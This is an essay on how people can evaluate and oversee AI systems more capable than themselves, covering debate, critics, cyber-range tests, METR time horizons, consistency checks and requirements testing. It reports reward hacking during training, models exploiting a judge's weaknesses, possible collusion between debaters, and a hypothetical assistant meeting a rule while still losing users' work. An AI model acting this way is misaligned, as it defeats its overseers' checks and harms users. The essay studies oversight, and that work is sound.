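Debate has helped some newer judges even when they could see everything the debaters saw. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming and logic problems and defended its answers to a weaker judge. In the debate version, the strong model also acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed with each answer and why.

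The critic helped in three of the five pairings tested. In one of them, Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to logic puzzles. Flash could solve 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself, while Pro solved 62.5 per cent. Adding the critic raised Flash's score as a judge by 14 points, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Across the three pairings, most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

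In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did far less checking after seeing the critic's opinion, and tended to treat that opinion as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that before using a critic, developers should test whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

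Judging a model is harder during training than in a single test, because the model adapts to whatever the judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a smaller one. When the judge saw each solution without criticism, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions began to fall. When the model also learned to criticise solutions, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

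The best accuracy with debate was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. This required limits on the critic. The researchers think that without these limits, models trained by debate will by default learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### People as judges

Experiments with human judges are fewer but more relevant to whether people can oversee systems that surpass them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people with strong prior beliefs could judge factual claims about COVID-19. They judged 70.1 per cent of the claims correctly with the help of debate, while AI judges role-playing people with similar backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5 per cent correctly.

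*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Many then read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent in the main debate group. Among people who dealt with a single consultant instead, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

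Some of the improvement may be luck, because the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and had only about 90 members. But a separate group that also read debates improved from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent before its members discussed what they had read. Although that rise was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run, it makes it less likely that luck explains the whole effect.

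The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that the larger models probably already knew many of the facts.

People can also be swayed by rhetoric instead of evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that giving one side a rhetorical advantage moved 369 people's verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that people are more likely to defer inappropriately to a system when they believe it knows more than they do.

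### Is help from the system circular?

An evaluator that cannot trust a system's answer seems to have no better reason to trust the system's argument for that answer, or a critique by a copy of the system. This objection is often right when the evaluator hears from only one advocate. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a consultant convinced judges as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so its arguments gave them no information about which answers were wrong.

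A critic's objections help a judge evaluate a system's answers if the judge is more likely to confirm an objection to a wrong answer than to a right one. Suppose that half of the answers are wrong, and that the judge confirms an objection to 60 per cent of the wrong answers and, mistakenly, to 5 per cent of the right ones. An answer then has a 92 per cent chance of being wrong if the judge confirms an objection to it, and about a 30 per cent chance if not. The judge doesn't have to trust the critic, but does need a way to check its objections.

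Opposed incentives lead the critic to look for objections, and independent checks stop it from winning with false ones. The judges in the 2024 study, for example, could use a tool that checked whether a quotation appeared in the article. With code, the judge can run a test the critic proposes. The critic may have the same training as the system, but the test result doesn't depend on either.

The procedure version of the claim is easy to satisfy if the critic counts as part of the evaluator, because the procedure then contains a copy of the system and must be at least as capable as the system at producing answers. But meeting this requirement is little evidence that the evaluation is sound. The task version counts only the judge's own skill, so it would have ruled out Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve few of the puzzles but judged much better with a critic's help.

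The reply to the circularity objection fails when the critic misses the same mistakes as the system. In the example above, the critic's success rate on wrong answers might drop from 60 to 5 per cent, and its objections would then give the judge no information. Adding more judges may not solve this, since *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best judges shared most of their mistakes. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that the weakest judges did better when two models worked through their disagreements than when the models argued. But cooperation can make shared mistakes harder to notice, because two models that start with the same error have no disagreement about it to work through.

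The two models' incentives must also be opposed in practice. Rewarding only the winner is meant to ensure this, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their version of debate assumes the models will argue against each other. If both would benefit from the same wrong verdict, their agreement is not evidence that the verdict is right.

Even two honest and well-informed opponents may leave the judge with a question whose answer nobody can check. If they argue before a factory's owner about whether to close it, they may agree about every past sale and cost and disagree only about what customers will want in five years, so the owner still has to guess.

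## Where do evaluations of frontier models hold up, and where do they fail?

Developers and governments can't wait five years to find out whether a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, gives good advice about factories. They therefore rely heavily on tasks whose outcomes anyone can confirm, as a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be. Designing such a task and interpreting its outcome can take a great deal of understanding, even though confirming the outcome takes little.

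### A network with no planted way in

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model must attack on its own. The designers of its earlier ranges planted a weak point in each. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By November AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy was meant to test whether models could find and exploit a route into a network when the designers had planted none.

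Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI then tested three OpenAI models on it without human help and with the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

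| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The designers of the Zero Energy test tried to leave no way in, so nobody could have written an answer key for it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found attack paths the institute had not intentionally placed. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

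Recording a success requires none of that research. For example, the designers of a range can put a secret string of characters in a protected file. An attacker who reports the string must have reached the file, so a program can score the attack by comparing two strings. This is another counterexample to the task version of the claim, because the scorer needs no skill at hacking, even though experts used their skill to secure the network.

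The test did not compare the models with human attackers, though some news coverage suggested that it did. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the test took five months to build, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that comparing these times means comparing passing a test with building one.

A setup error makes the result harder to interpret. AISI mistakenly gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. They did go on to compromise the network, but this is better evidence of what they can do once inside than of whether they can get in. A program that only checks whether the attacker reached its goal would not detect the difference, so someone who understood the network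 had to find the mistake and judge how much it mattered. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The range also had no security team watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection on a live network.

### When every run succeeds

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result. Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so success rates cannot distinguish them, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of its predecessor's time and about 40 per cent of the money.

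But neither figure shows the hardest network the models could have broken into. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier range. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay challenging for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used.

One confirmed break-in proves that a model can break into that network under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures prove less, because it might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts. One success may therefore be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but showing that a model is safe because it lacks an ability requires a test that it fails and good reason to think that nobody else could get it to pass. AISI's results support OpenAI's decision to give the Astra models its highest cyber-risk rating, but evaluators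 can no longer use the institute's hardest range to show that a model this strong deserves a lower one.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR has a way of putting a number on difficulty. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve to the results, which predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. One way to write such a curve is

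p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. With h at 8 hours and β at 1, the model would complete 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, 50 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Optimisation tasks can be used to measure results better than any their makers have achieved. If the score is how fast a program runs, timing it can show that a model has beaten the best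 human entry, and no answer key caps the score.

The time horizon still depends on people. A program can confirm that a model has finished a task, but the horizon is measured in human hours, so somebody has to establish how long the task takes a person. This gets harder as tasks get longer. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and has more often had to estimate, rather than measure, how long they take people.

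The method also needs tasks that models fail. If a model completes nearly everything, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. Cotra gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it had then. Most of those tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains for the original set.

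In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, examined how errors in the measured human completion times affect METR's time horizons. METR's original analysis averaged the times of people who finished a task and ignored those who failed. If two fast workers finish a task and three others give up, that average makes the task look shorter than it is. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours might really be about 4 or 23.

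The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the growth rate, just as an answer key that lowers every score doesn't change the ranking. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task difficulty. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the measured growth rate could also be wrong.

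Tasks that take people ten times as long may not always be harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for tasks longer than that. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

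Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the length of the tasks models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year. Equally demanding tasks would then take some 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of one person's full-time work. METR would run short of people, time and money well before it lost the ability to recognise a correct result.

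### Work that someone has to judge

Some work has no outcome that a program can confirm, so someone has to judge it. METR's tests include such work, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving at it too. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's employees considered none of these evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

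Models may be gaining judgement more slowly than other abilities, possibly because of how developers train them. When a program can check answers, developers can reward a model for millions of correct ones, but they have no comparable supply of research proposals whose quality they know. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify, but cautions that other work may not have seen the same acceleration. It finds no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models work without external tools, and suggests this is because developers have not focused their recent training on that setup. Checkability may therefore matter mainly because it determines what developers can train models to do.

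Alternatively, the scorers may have underrated the models' designs. Like Maria choosing a film, METR's researchers have some authority because they know which evaluations they need. But whether a new evaluation would measure an ability accurately is a question of fact. If a model designed a better one and they didn't see why it was better, they would score it as useless, which would be Soboroff's ceiling again. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and the simpler explanation is that the designs were poor. As models improve, though, METR will have less reason to assume that a design its staff reject is bad.

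A research proposal has no outcome to confirm until somebody carries it out, so experts have to judge it in advance. Some arithmetic shows how wrong they would have to be for an excellent model to look bad. Suppose that experts label the better proposal in each of 100 pairs, that any two experts agree on 82 per cent of the pairs, and that a model agrees with an expert's labels on only half. Suppose also that each expert picks the better proposal with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

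a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82,

which gives a = 0.9. A perfect judge would then match an expert's label 90 per cent of the time, so random mistakes by the experts can't explain a score of 50 per cent.

A perfect judge would score 50 per cent only if half of the labels were wrong. The experts could still agree if they made the same mistakes, perhaps because they had all learned to prefer a fashionable kind of proposal. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that experts are fallible.

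A model could also score below 50 per cent. On 100 pairs, a judge who tossed a coin would usually score between about 40 and 60, so a score of 45 might be bad luck. A score of 30 almost certainly would not be. The model would be telling the proposals apart but preferring the ones the experts reject, so reversing its choices would make it agree with the experts more often. Either the model or the experts would then have the wrong idea of what makes a proposal good, and we could not tell which from the score.

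Agreement between several new models would not settle the question, since models often make the same mistakes. A better test would be to fund both proposals in a random sample of the pairs and compare the results, because that evidence would come from neither the experts nor the models. This would be slow and expensive, and the sample would have to be fairly large because good proposals sometimes fail through bad luck. Somebody would still have to judge which project had taught researchers more.

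### Questions that people find easy

An evaluator can also look for tasks that people still do as well as the system or better. Suppose a developer collects 500 questions that people find easy but some model has answered incorrectly, such as how many chairs are in a photograph. People can mark the answers without special expertise, however capable the system is at everything else.

A model that answers 97 per cent of the questions on a 500-question exam correctly in a single try might always fail the same 15 questions, in which case repeating the exam would change nothing. Or it might have an independent 3 per cent chance of failing each question on every try. It would then answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 0.97⁵, or about 86 per cent, of the time, so it would get about 15 questions wrong in one pass but fail about 70 at least once over five passes.

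Repeating a test helps find occasional faults, costs little and takes no skill. Sometimes the evaluator doesn't even need to know the correct answer, because if a model gives contradictory answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong. This works even for questions that no person could answer.

The people marking such an exam could also pass it, so the exam counts against the general version of the claim but is compatible with the task version.

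The exam is also poor evidence of how often a particular user will see a model fail in ordinary use, because the developer chose questions that had already caused trouble. It can show that a model still makes elementary mistakes.

### Predicting performance from what a task demands

To predict results on new tasks, an evaluator needs to know what makes a task hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides scales for 18 kinds of demand, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and how unusual a question is. A rubric describes each level, starting at 0 for tasks that do not make that demand.

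The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, and tested 15 language models on those questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon works the same way, but its only scale is the time a task takes humans. With 18 scales, evaluators can see, for instance, that a model reasons well but knows little chemistry.

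They then trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It predicted better than programs that used the text of the questions, especially on kinds of task absent from its training data. A company could in principle rate the demands of its own work and estimate how likely a model is to succeed before trying it. The clerk in the mathematics exam could count correct answers but had no idea how hard the questions were, and ratings like these would supply that information.

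The rater does not have to be able to answer the questions. GPT-4o's ratings helped predict the results of OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. Someone can often see that a question requires university physics and a long chain of reasoning without being able to follow it. But the method still needs correct answers for the questions used to fit the predictions, and enough of them must be too hard for the model. The rater must also recognise what a task demands, which may be difficult if experts do not yet know how to approach it.

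Predictions based on rated demands work best when failures become steadily more common as demands rise. Occasional failures on easy questions are harder to predict because those questions make few demands on a person. An evaluator might therefore use rated demands to estimate a model's average performance but still need to test it repeatedly to find these occasional failures.

Any such prediction also assumes that a system behaves under test as it typically does in use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because the horizons were estimated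 from another index rather than measured by METR. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, where goals may be unclear, information may be missing, and a person often has to judge whether the result is good.

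## Can testing against stated requirements replace a capable evaluator?

When a goal is unclear, engineers usually try to agree in writing on what a system must do before anyone tests it. The evaluator then only has to decide whether the system meets each condition on a list, not whether it is good in general.

### From a need to a test

Suppose a city wants a footbridge. Its engineers begin by *eliciting* needs, which means finding out what everyone affected wants from the bridge. The city wants it to hold a festival crowd, for example, and wheelchair users want to cross without help. The engineers then turn each need into a *requirement*, a condition that somebody can test the bridge against. They might replace "The bridge must be strong", which is too vague to test, with "The deck must sag by no more than 8 centimetres under 500 kilograms per square metre."

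The engineers trace each requirement to the parts of the design meant to meet it, and to a test. This exposes requirements that nobody plans to test and parts that serve no stated purpose. The full set of requirements is the *specification*. *Verification* is checking that the bridge meets its specification, for instance by covering the deck with bags of water and measuring the sag. *Validation* is checking that the specification captures what people want. A bridge could pass every test and still be useless to wheelchair users because nobody thought to limit the ramp's slope.

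An inspector can measure a bridge's sag without being able to design the bridge. In *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025) write that across engineering, working out how a given design will perform is usually easier than finding a design that performs as required, partly because most engineering software only works out how a given design will perform.

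Testing against stated requirements seems to avoid the weakest premise of the original argument, that a more capable system produces outputs beyond the evaluator's ability. A machine far more intelligent than any engineer might design a bridge for reasons an inspector could never follow, but the inspector could still measure how far the bridge sags.

### Specifying how to recognise a stop sign

Requirements are harder to write for tasks that people do without knowing how they do them. "Return only images that contain stop signs" is clear to a person, but nobody can turn it into a rule that picks out all such images and no others. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry proposes that the specification for such a task include the measures evaluators will use, the acceptable values of those measures, and the facts about the system's context that justify those values.

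Berry's example is a system that collects images for training a self-driving car. Out of 1,000 images, 200 contain a stop sign. The system returns 400 images, of which 190 contain one. Its *recall*, the share of stop-sign images it found, is 190/200, or 95 per cent. Its *precision*, the share of returned images that are correct, is 190/400, or 47.5 per cent. The low precision does little harm here, because people can check the 400 images and discard the wrong ones more quickly than they could search all 1,000.

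The same precision would be dangerous in the car itself. Nobody would have time to check each image before the car braked, so it would stop more often for signs that weren't there than for real ones, and the drivers behind might run into it. The precision would also fall if signs were rarer on the road than in the collection. If 2 per cent instead of 20 per cent of the car's images contained a sign, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7 per cent.

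Berry suggests requiring such a system to do at least as well as people. Experts label a set of images, and their average recall and precision become the thresholds. Berry guesses that both would be about 99 per cent, though somebody would have to test this. If the guess is right, the image collector fails, because discarding wrong images does not recover the ten stop signs it missed.

A clerk could apply these thresholds, but people supply the answers used to score the system. If the system correctly recognises signs in fog that all the experts miss, it loses marks, as a search engine does when it is right and its answer key is wrong. Surveyors could make a better answer key by mapping the signs on a clear day, so they wouldn't need the system's ability to see through fog.

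### Checking the design instead of the behaviour

Some requirements concern how a system works, so an evaluator can check them without running it. In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) derived a set of these from air traffic control, particularly arrival control, which keeps incoming aircraft moving efficiently and a safe distance apart.

They concluded that an AI system for this work would have to learn in several ways, add new tasks to what it already knows, cope with change, and let people understand its decisions. They broke these down into narrower requirements. For example, controllers must be able to switch off individual tasks, and the system must alert a person when it has little confidence in a decision. If the minimum distance between aircraft changes, the system should adapt quickly, ideally as soon as someone tells it.

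An engineer with access to the design can check whether each task has its own switch without being good at directing aircraft. Checking the design is useful before anyone has built the system, or when testing it on real traffic would be too dangerous. It works less well for the alert, because the design may include a part that estimates confidence, but only experience can show whether the estimates are accurate. Bieger and Thórisson present their list as a minimum, so a system could satisfy it and still be unfit for the job.

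They also point out that air traffic control may reject a system that makes fewer mistakes than people on average, because nobody can be sure it won't fail unpredictably. Human controllers earn trust through certification, regular retraining, limits on working hours and colleagues who notice when they behave oddly. None of this requires a supervisor who is better at the work than the controller, but it relies on long experience of how human controllers fail.

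### Recomputing an engineer's answer

Electric power engineering is a favorable case for testing against written requirements, because physical laws and published standards determine much of what counts as a good answer. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) gives AI agents 41 kinds of task, such as setting protective relays and scheduling generators. A program recomputes the physical quantities from each agent's answer and tests them against hard constraints. The program ignores any explanation the agent gives, so a fluent argument cannot make an impossible plan pass.

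In a simplified version of one task, a village needs 100 kilowatts for an hour. Its generator can supply 60, its battery 30 and its link to the main grid 20. One agent proposes 70 from the generator and 30 from the battery. This plan balances supply and demand but overloads the generator, so the agent scores zero. Another agent proposes 60 from the generator, 30 from the battery and 10 from the grid. This plan breaks no limits, so the agent's score depends on how much more the plan costs than the cheapest one that works.

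The program needs only addition and a few comparisons to check whether a plan is allowed. To score the plan, it also needs a solver that finds the cheapest one, and Trashchenkov does not prove that the solver always succeeds. But the program calculates the cost of both plans, so it can detect when an agent's plan is cheaper than the solver's. It then caps the agent's score at full marks and treats the case as a sign that the reference needs correcting.

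Trashchenkov tested three agents in June 2026. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Cursor's agent each met all the constraints on 40 of the 41 public tasks, and on all 41 when the program generated new cases. OpenCode, running a free model, did so on 39 and 40. The benchmark hardly separates the best agents, but it identifies weaker ones, including one that reported a fault current a thousand times too small.

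In one case, all three agents gave the same answer and the evaluator marked them all wrong. The task was to find the damaged section of a power line from indicators that register only faults further down the line. If indicators A, B and C are placed in that order going out from a substation, and only A has registered a fault, the damage must be between A and B. The evaluator's code assumed that the indicator at the far end of the damaged section would also register the fault, so from these readings it would have put the damage between the substation and A.

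The benchmark's own checks had missed the bug because the solver and the evaluator used the same faulty code. Trashchenkov found it by inspecting a task that every agent had failed in the same way, and recommends inspecting such tasks as a routine test of benchmarks. A shared failure can also be the agents' own mistake, as it was for all three agents on a task about scheduling storage. The method will also become less useful as tasks get harder, because strong agents will more often fail the same tasks even when the benchmark has no bug.

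So the program can evaluate agents without being able to do the engineering, as long as somebody has correctly translated the engineering into code. Trashchenkov checked the code by working out the answers to three kinds of task by hand. The networks in the benchmark are small and many of the calculations are simplified, so a high score shows that an agent knows the methods, but not that it could run a national grid.

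### Testing without a right answer

The power benchmark can recompute its answers, but many programs are written to find answers that nobody can get another way. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described this difficulty in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). An *oracle* is whatever software testers use to decide whether a program passed a test, and the lack of a reliable one is called the oracle problem. Kaner stresses in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that real oracles are fallible. They can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, as the power benchmark did when it rejected three correct answers.

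Sometimes an older system can provide the correct answers to test against. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, had language models convert code written for Oracle's database software to run on PostgreSQL, an open-source alternative. They tested 216 converted units against the original database and could show that 108 were correct. They had learned little from a clean installation, since code can install without errors and still do the wrong thing. They also tried a judge model that compared the meaning of the old and new code, but its verdict changed on 16.2 per cent of the items when they ran it again.

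If no such system exists, a tester can still check how answers to related questions fit together. This is called *metamorphic testing*. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose it for systems whose answers people cannot judge. They look for rules of the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …),

where f is the system. If the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on are related in the way P describes, correct answers must be related in the way Q describes.

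Suppose a forecasting system gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup. A team has to survive the group stage to win, so Argentina's chance of surviving it must be at least 50 per cent. If the system puts that chance at 40 per cent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The tester knows this before the tournament starts and without any skill at predicting football, but does not know which forecast to correct.

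Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It values each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the valuation, because the player had no choice. In 400,000 such tests, the valuation changed by more than 0.25 about 200 times. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change the valuation either, but it did so by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 positions. In one game, the program gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at zero once the move was made.

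A beginner who knows the rules of chess can understand these checks, so the task version of the claim is false for finding this kind of fault. Making Leela stronger by letting it search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A program that looked for inconsistent valuations found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

Consistency is much weaker evidence that a system is right. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 0.01 per cent chance of winning the tournament and a 0.02 per cent chance of getting through the group stage is consistent, but a football fan could tell that both numbers are far too low.

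*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports tests in which three models, including GPT-4, answered a question and then altered versions of it, and a check compared the answers. In about 27 per cent of cases, the original answer was wrong but the check missed the error, often because the model repeated it. In about 11 per cent, the original answer was right but the check found a fault, probably in an answer to an altered question. A test that only compared the original answer with a key would have missed these faults.

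False alarms were common for some checks. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the tool used in these tests, reports an average failure rate of 18 per cent over 561,267 runs. The researchers examined 937 apparent failures by hand and found that the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the check and the task. For example, rewording a sentence may accidentally change its meaning, and with it the correct answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) adds that two differently worded answers may both be acceptable. The researchers also used another language model to measure how similar the answers were, so its mistakes could affect the verdicts.

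Writing good checks is also a skill, and developers increasingly leave it to language models. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies and found that 38 of them reported checks that were too loose to catch the faults they should, and 11 reported checks so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. Loose checks are more dangerous for an evaluator who can't judge the output independently, because a false alarm at least prompts someone to look again.

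### Requirements that nobody thought of

The Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed from side to side under the crowds. People adjusted their steps to the movement, which made it worse. The design codes of the time did not cover this effect, so an inspector who checked the bridge only against them would have passed it. Japanese researchers had described the effect in 1993, and once the London engineers understood it, they could test for it by having more and more people walk across. To catch the problem, the inspector would have needed to know about the effect but would not have needed to be a better designer than the engineers.

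Neema and colleagues call a problem "open-world" when the evaluator must first work out what to measure. An experienced engineer may realise that a particular choice of material calls for a vibration test that isn't on the standard list, while a less experienced one runs every listed test and misses the problem. Bridge builders can draw on centuries of failures to decide which tests to list. General-purpose AI systems have a short history and far more uses than bridges, and their behaviour changes from one model to the next.

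Suppose a company requires its AI assistant never to delete a customer's file without permission. The requirement is easy to test, but the assistant could comply and still lose the customer's work by overwriting the file or moving it somewhere nobody will look. It could also ask for permission in words the customer doesn't understand. The company can add a requirement for each of these once somebody thinks of it, but a more capable assistant will know more ways to lose the work while complying, including some its evaluators have not imagined.

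The argument for a capable evaluator is somewhat stronger here. A violation may be easy to recognise once somebody has described it, but describing every important violation in advance may take as much ingenuity as finding them. Other people and AI systems can help by proposing requirements, as a critic in a debate proposes objections, and the company then only has to decide whether it wants each one.

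The company can also restrict what the assistant can do. For example, it can deny the assistant's account permission to change files. A technician can confirm this restriction in minutes, without having to predict what the assistant might try. The restriction does depend on the security of the computer system, which a strong enough hacker might defeat. It also leaves the assistant unable to edit files, which may be much of what the customers wanted it to do.

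Passing a fixed list of tests proves even less when the system's developers have seen the tests. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes twelve requirements that any generally intelligent system would have to meet, with a public test for each. Failing a test shows that a system violates a requirement, but a developer who knows the tests could build an unintelligent system that passes them all. Šprogar therefore treats a pass as meaningful only if the designers did not know the tests, and reports no such pass.

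One of the twelve requirements, that a system must begin without any knowledge of its environment, shows a further limit. A tester can check whether fresh copies of the system start out the same, but this cannot reveal knowledge they all share. The requirement may also be wrong. A language model trained on most of the internet violates it however capable the model is, and many people would conclude that general intelligence doesn't require starting without such knowledge.

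### Requirements such as "helpful" and "safe"

The qualities people most want from general-purpose AI are hard to state as tests. A company might test a chatbot for helpfulness by requiring that customers not contact the company again about the same problem within a week. The chatbot could meet this requirement by solving problems or by frustrating customers until they give up. To find out which happened, the company has to ask the customers. They can answer without having the chatbot's abilities, because they are the authority on whether it helped them.

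Engineers met the same difficulty with much simpler machines. *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, a NIST workshop paper, discusses an air-conditioning system. Engineers can specify the temperature and humidity, but the aim is a comfortable room, and nobody knows the exact formula for comfort. The system might have to learn it by observing when people turn the ventilator on and off. One contributor argued that evaluators can measure performance only from somebody's point of view, since a result valuable to one person may be worth little to another.

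"Safe" is harder, because it often depends on facts that users do not know. Suppose a medical chatbot must not recommend a dangerous dose. If it suggests an unusual dose for a patient with kidney failure, the evaluator still needs medical knowledge to tell whether that dose is dangerous. A hospital could instead forbid any dose above the limit in a standard reference book. A clerk could check that rule, but the chatbot would fail even in the rare cases where a specialist would agree with a higher dose.

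Even precise requirements depend on assumptions about the world. Berry uses a formula by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson to express this:

D, S ⊢ R.

R is what people want to happen in the world, S is the specification of the system, and D is a set of assumptions about the world it operates in. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from D and S. For the self-driving car, R might be that the car stops at stop signs, and S that the system recognises 99 per cent of the signs in a set of test images. R follows from S only with assumptions in D, such as that the brakes work and that signs on the road look like those in the test. If snow covers the signs, the system still meets S, but the car may not stop.

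Logic can confirm that the requirements (R) follow from the assumptions about the world (D) and the specification (S), and a mathematical proof can sometimes establish that a program meets S. Only evidence about the world can show that D is true. For a system that learns from data, D must include the assumption that the data are accurate and representative.

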